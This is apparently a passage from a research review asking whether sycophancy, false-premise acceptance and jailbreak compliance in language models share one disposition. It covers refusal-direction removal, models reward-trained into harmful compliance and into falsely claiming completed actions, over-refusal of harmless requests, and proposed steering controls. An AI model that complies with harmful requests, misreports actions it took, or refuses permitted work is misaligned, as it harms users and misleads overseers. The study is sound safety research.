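The table gives harmful compliance and false acceptance as percentages. The last row shows the reward-trained models after some further training.

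| Version | Qwen, harmful compliance | Qwen, false acceptance | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.6 | 60.8 | 23.3 | 16.0 |
| Refusal direction removed | 68.7 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 12.5 |
| Rewarded for harmful compliance | 74.4 | 98.8 | 80.7 | 97.0 |
| Trained to imitate harmful answers | 67.3 | 96.8 | 46.0 | 98.3 |
| Rewarded, then trained to admit limits | 73.6 | 78.8 | 75.6 | 2.0 |

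In Llama, removing the refusal direction raised harmful compliance by 54 points but slightly lowered false acceptance. Imitation raised harmful compliance by only 23 points and false acceptance by 82. A single variable couldn't produce both results, so the refusal direction doesn't seem to control compliance in general, at least in Llama. In Qwen, however, removing it raised false acceptance by 15 points.

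The reward-trained models are the best evidence for a broad tendency to comply. The reward concerned only harmful requests, yet both models began to accept almost any question about nonexistent things. They also claimed to have completed actions they had no way of performing. They still judged harmful requests to be against policy about as firmly as the original models did, so they hadn't lost the ability to recognise harm.

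This doesn't show that the original models already had such a tendency. The training rewarded answers that complied and penalised those that didn't, so the models may have learned a new and very general rule never to decline.

The behaviours the models had learned were also easy to separate with further training. Kabir and Tiganj rewarded the models for saying when they couldn't fulfil a request, using 16 prompts that covered false premises, unavailable tools and similar problems. Llama's false acceptance fell from 97% to 2%, while its harmful compliance fell by only 5 points. Qwen showed the same pattern, though its false acceptance fell less.

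Kabir and Tiganj didn't measure sycophancy. The steering study on authority bias measured responses to false presuppositions, but it derived its vector from deference to a source and didn't test jailbreaks.

*H-Neurons* comes closest to covering all three failures. Amplifying a small set of neurons associated with made-up answers generally made models more compliant on tests of false premises, sycophancy and jailbreaks. A shared variable would produce this result, but it fills only one row of the table, and the tests weren't balanced.

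No published study seems to have aimed a separate intervention at each of the three failures and measured all nine effects with balanced tests.

### Controls for a steering claim

If steering a model against sycophancy also made false-premise acceptance and jailbreaks rarer, researchers would still need to rule out several other explanations before concluding that a single compliance disposition is behind all three.

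The researchers should repeat the experiment with a few dozen random vectors of the same length, applied at the same layers, and check that the sycophancy vector has a larger effect than nearly all of them. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 to any given direction, so if random vectors weaken refusal, it is probably not mainly because they oppose the refusal direction. A stricter comparison would shuffle the labels on the examples used to build the sycophancy vector, which gives vectors made from the model's ordinary activations.

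**Reverse-keyed items.** The tests should be balanced, to show whether steering changed the model's threshold or improved its judgement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues included agreement with true claims for this reason, and Buchan found that steering against sycophancy reduced such agreement. Li and colleagues report refusals of harmless requests for two traits, but not for sycophancy. A vector for self-awareness made the models comply with more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones, as a change in threshold would.

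After removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction, researchers should remeasure its effect on both sycophancy and jailbreaks. If the vector still reduces sycophancy but no longer affects jailbreaks, the connection between the two depended on the overlap. If it still affects both, they may share something else.

The second result would need careful interpretation, because removing one direction might not remove all of the core that Joad and colleagues found in different kinds of refusal.

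A damaged model may produce nonsense that a judge counts as neither agreement nor compliance, making all three failures look rarer. Li and colleagues excluded unintelligible answers from their results, and nearly all of their runs produced few.

The tests of general ability are less reassuring. The reported results cover three traits, none of which is sycophancy. Scores on one test changed by up to 12 points in Qwen2.5 7B. On a trivia test, every Qwen model scored exactly the same with and without steering, which could mean that the steering wasn't active.

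Researchers should also check whether answers that seem to comply are actually harmful. In Kabir and Tiganj's study, a further check failed to confirm harm in about a third of the imitation-trained Llama's compliant answers.

If a single disposition underlies all three failures, adding a vector for it and subtracting that vector should have opposite effects on each of them. Researchers should also derive a vector from each failure in turn, because a sycophancy vector could affect jailbreaks even if a jailbreak vector doesn't affect sycophancy.

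Both tests need failure rates that can both rise and fall measurably. Siu and colleagues tested only suppressing refusal, partly because their models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and partly because adding the refusal direction tends to make a model refuse everything. Jailbreaks that work about half the time, combined with weaker steering, would let researchers detect both increases and decreases.
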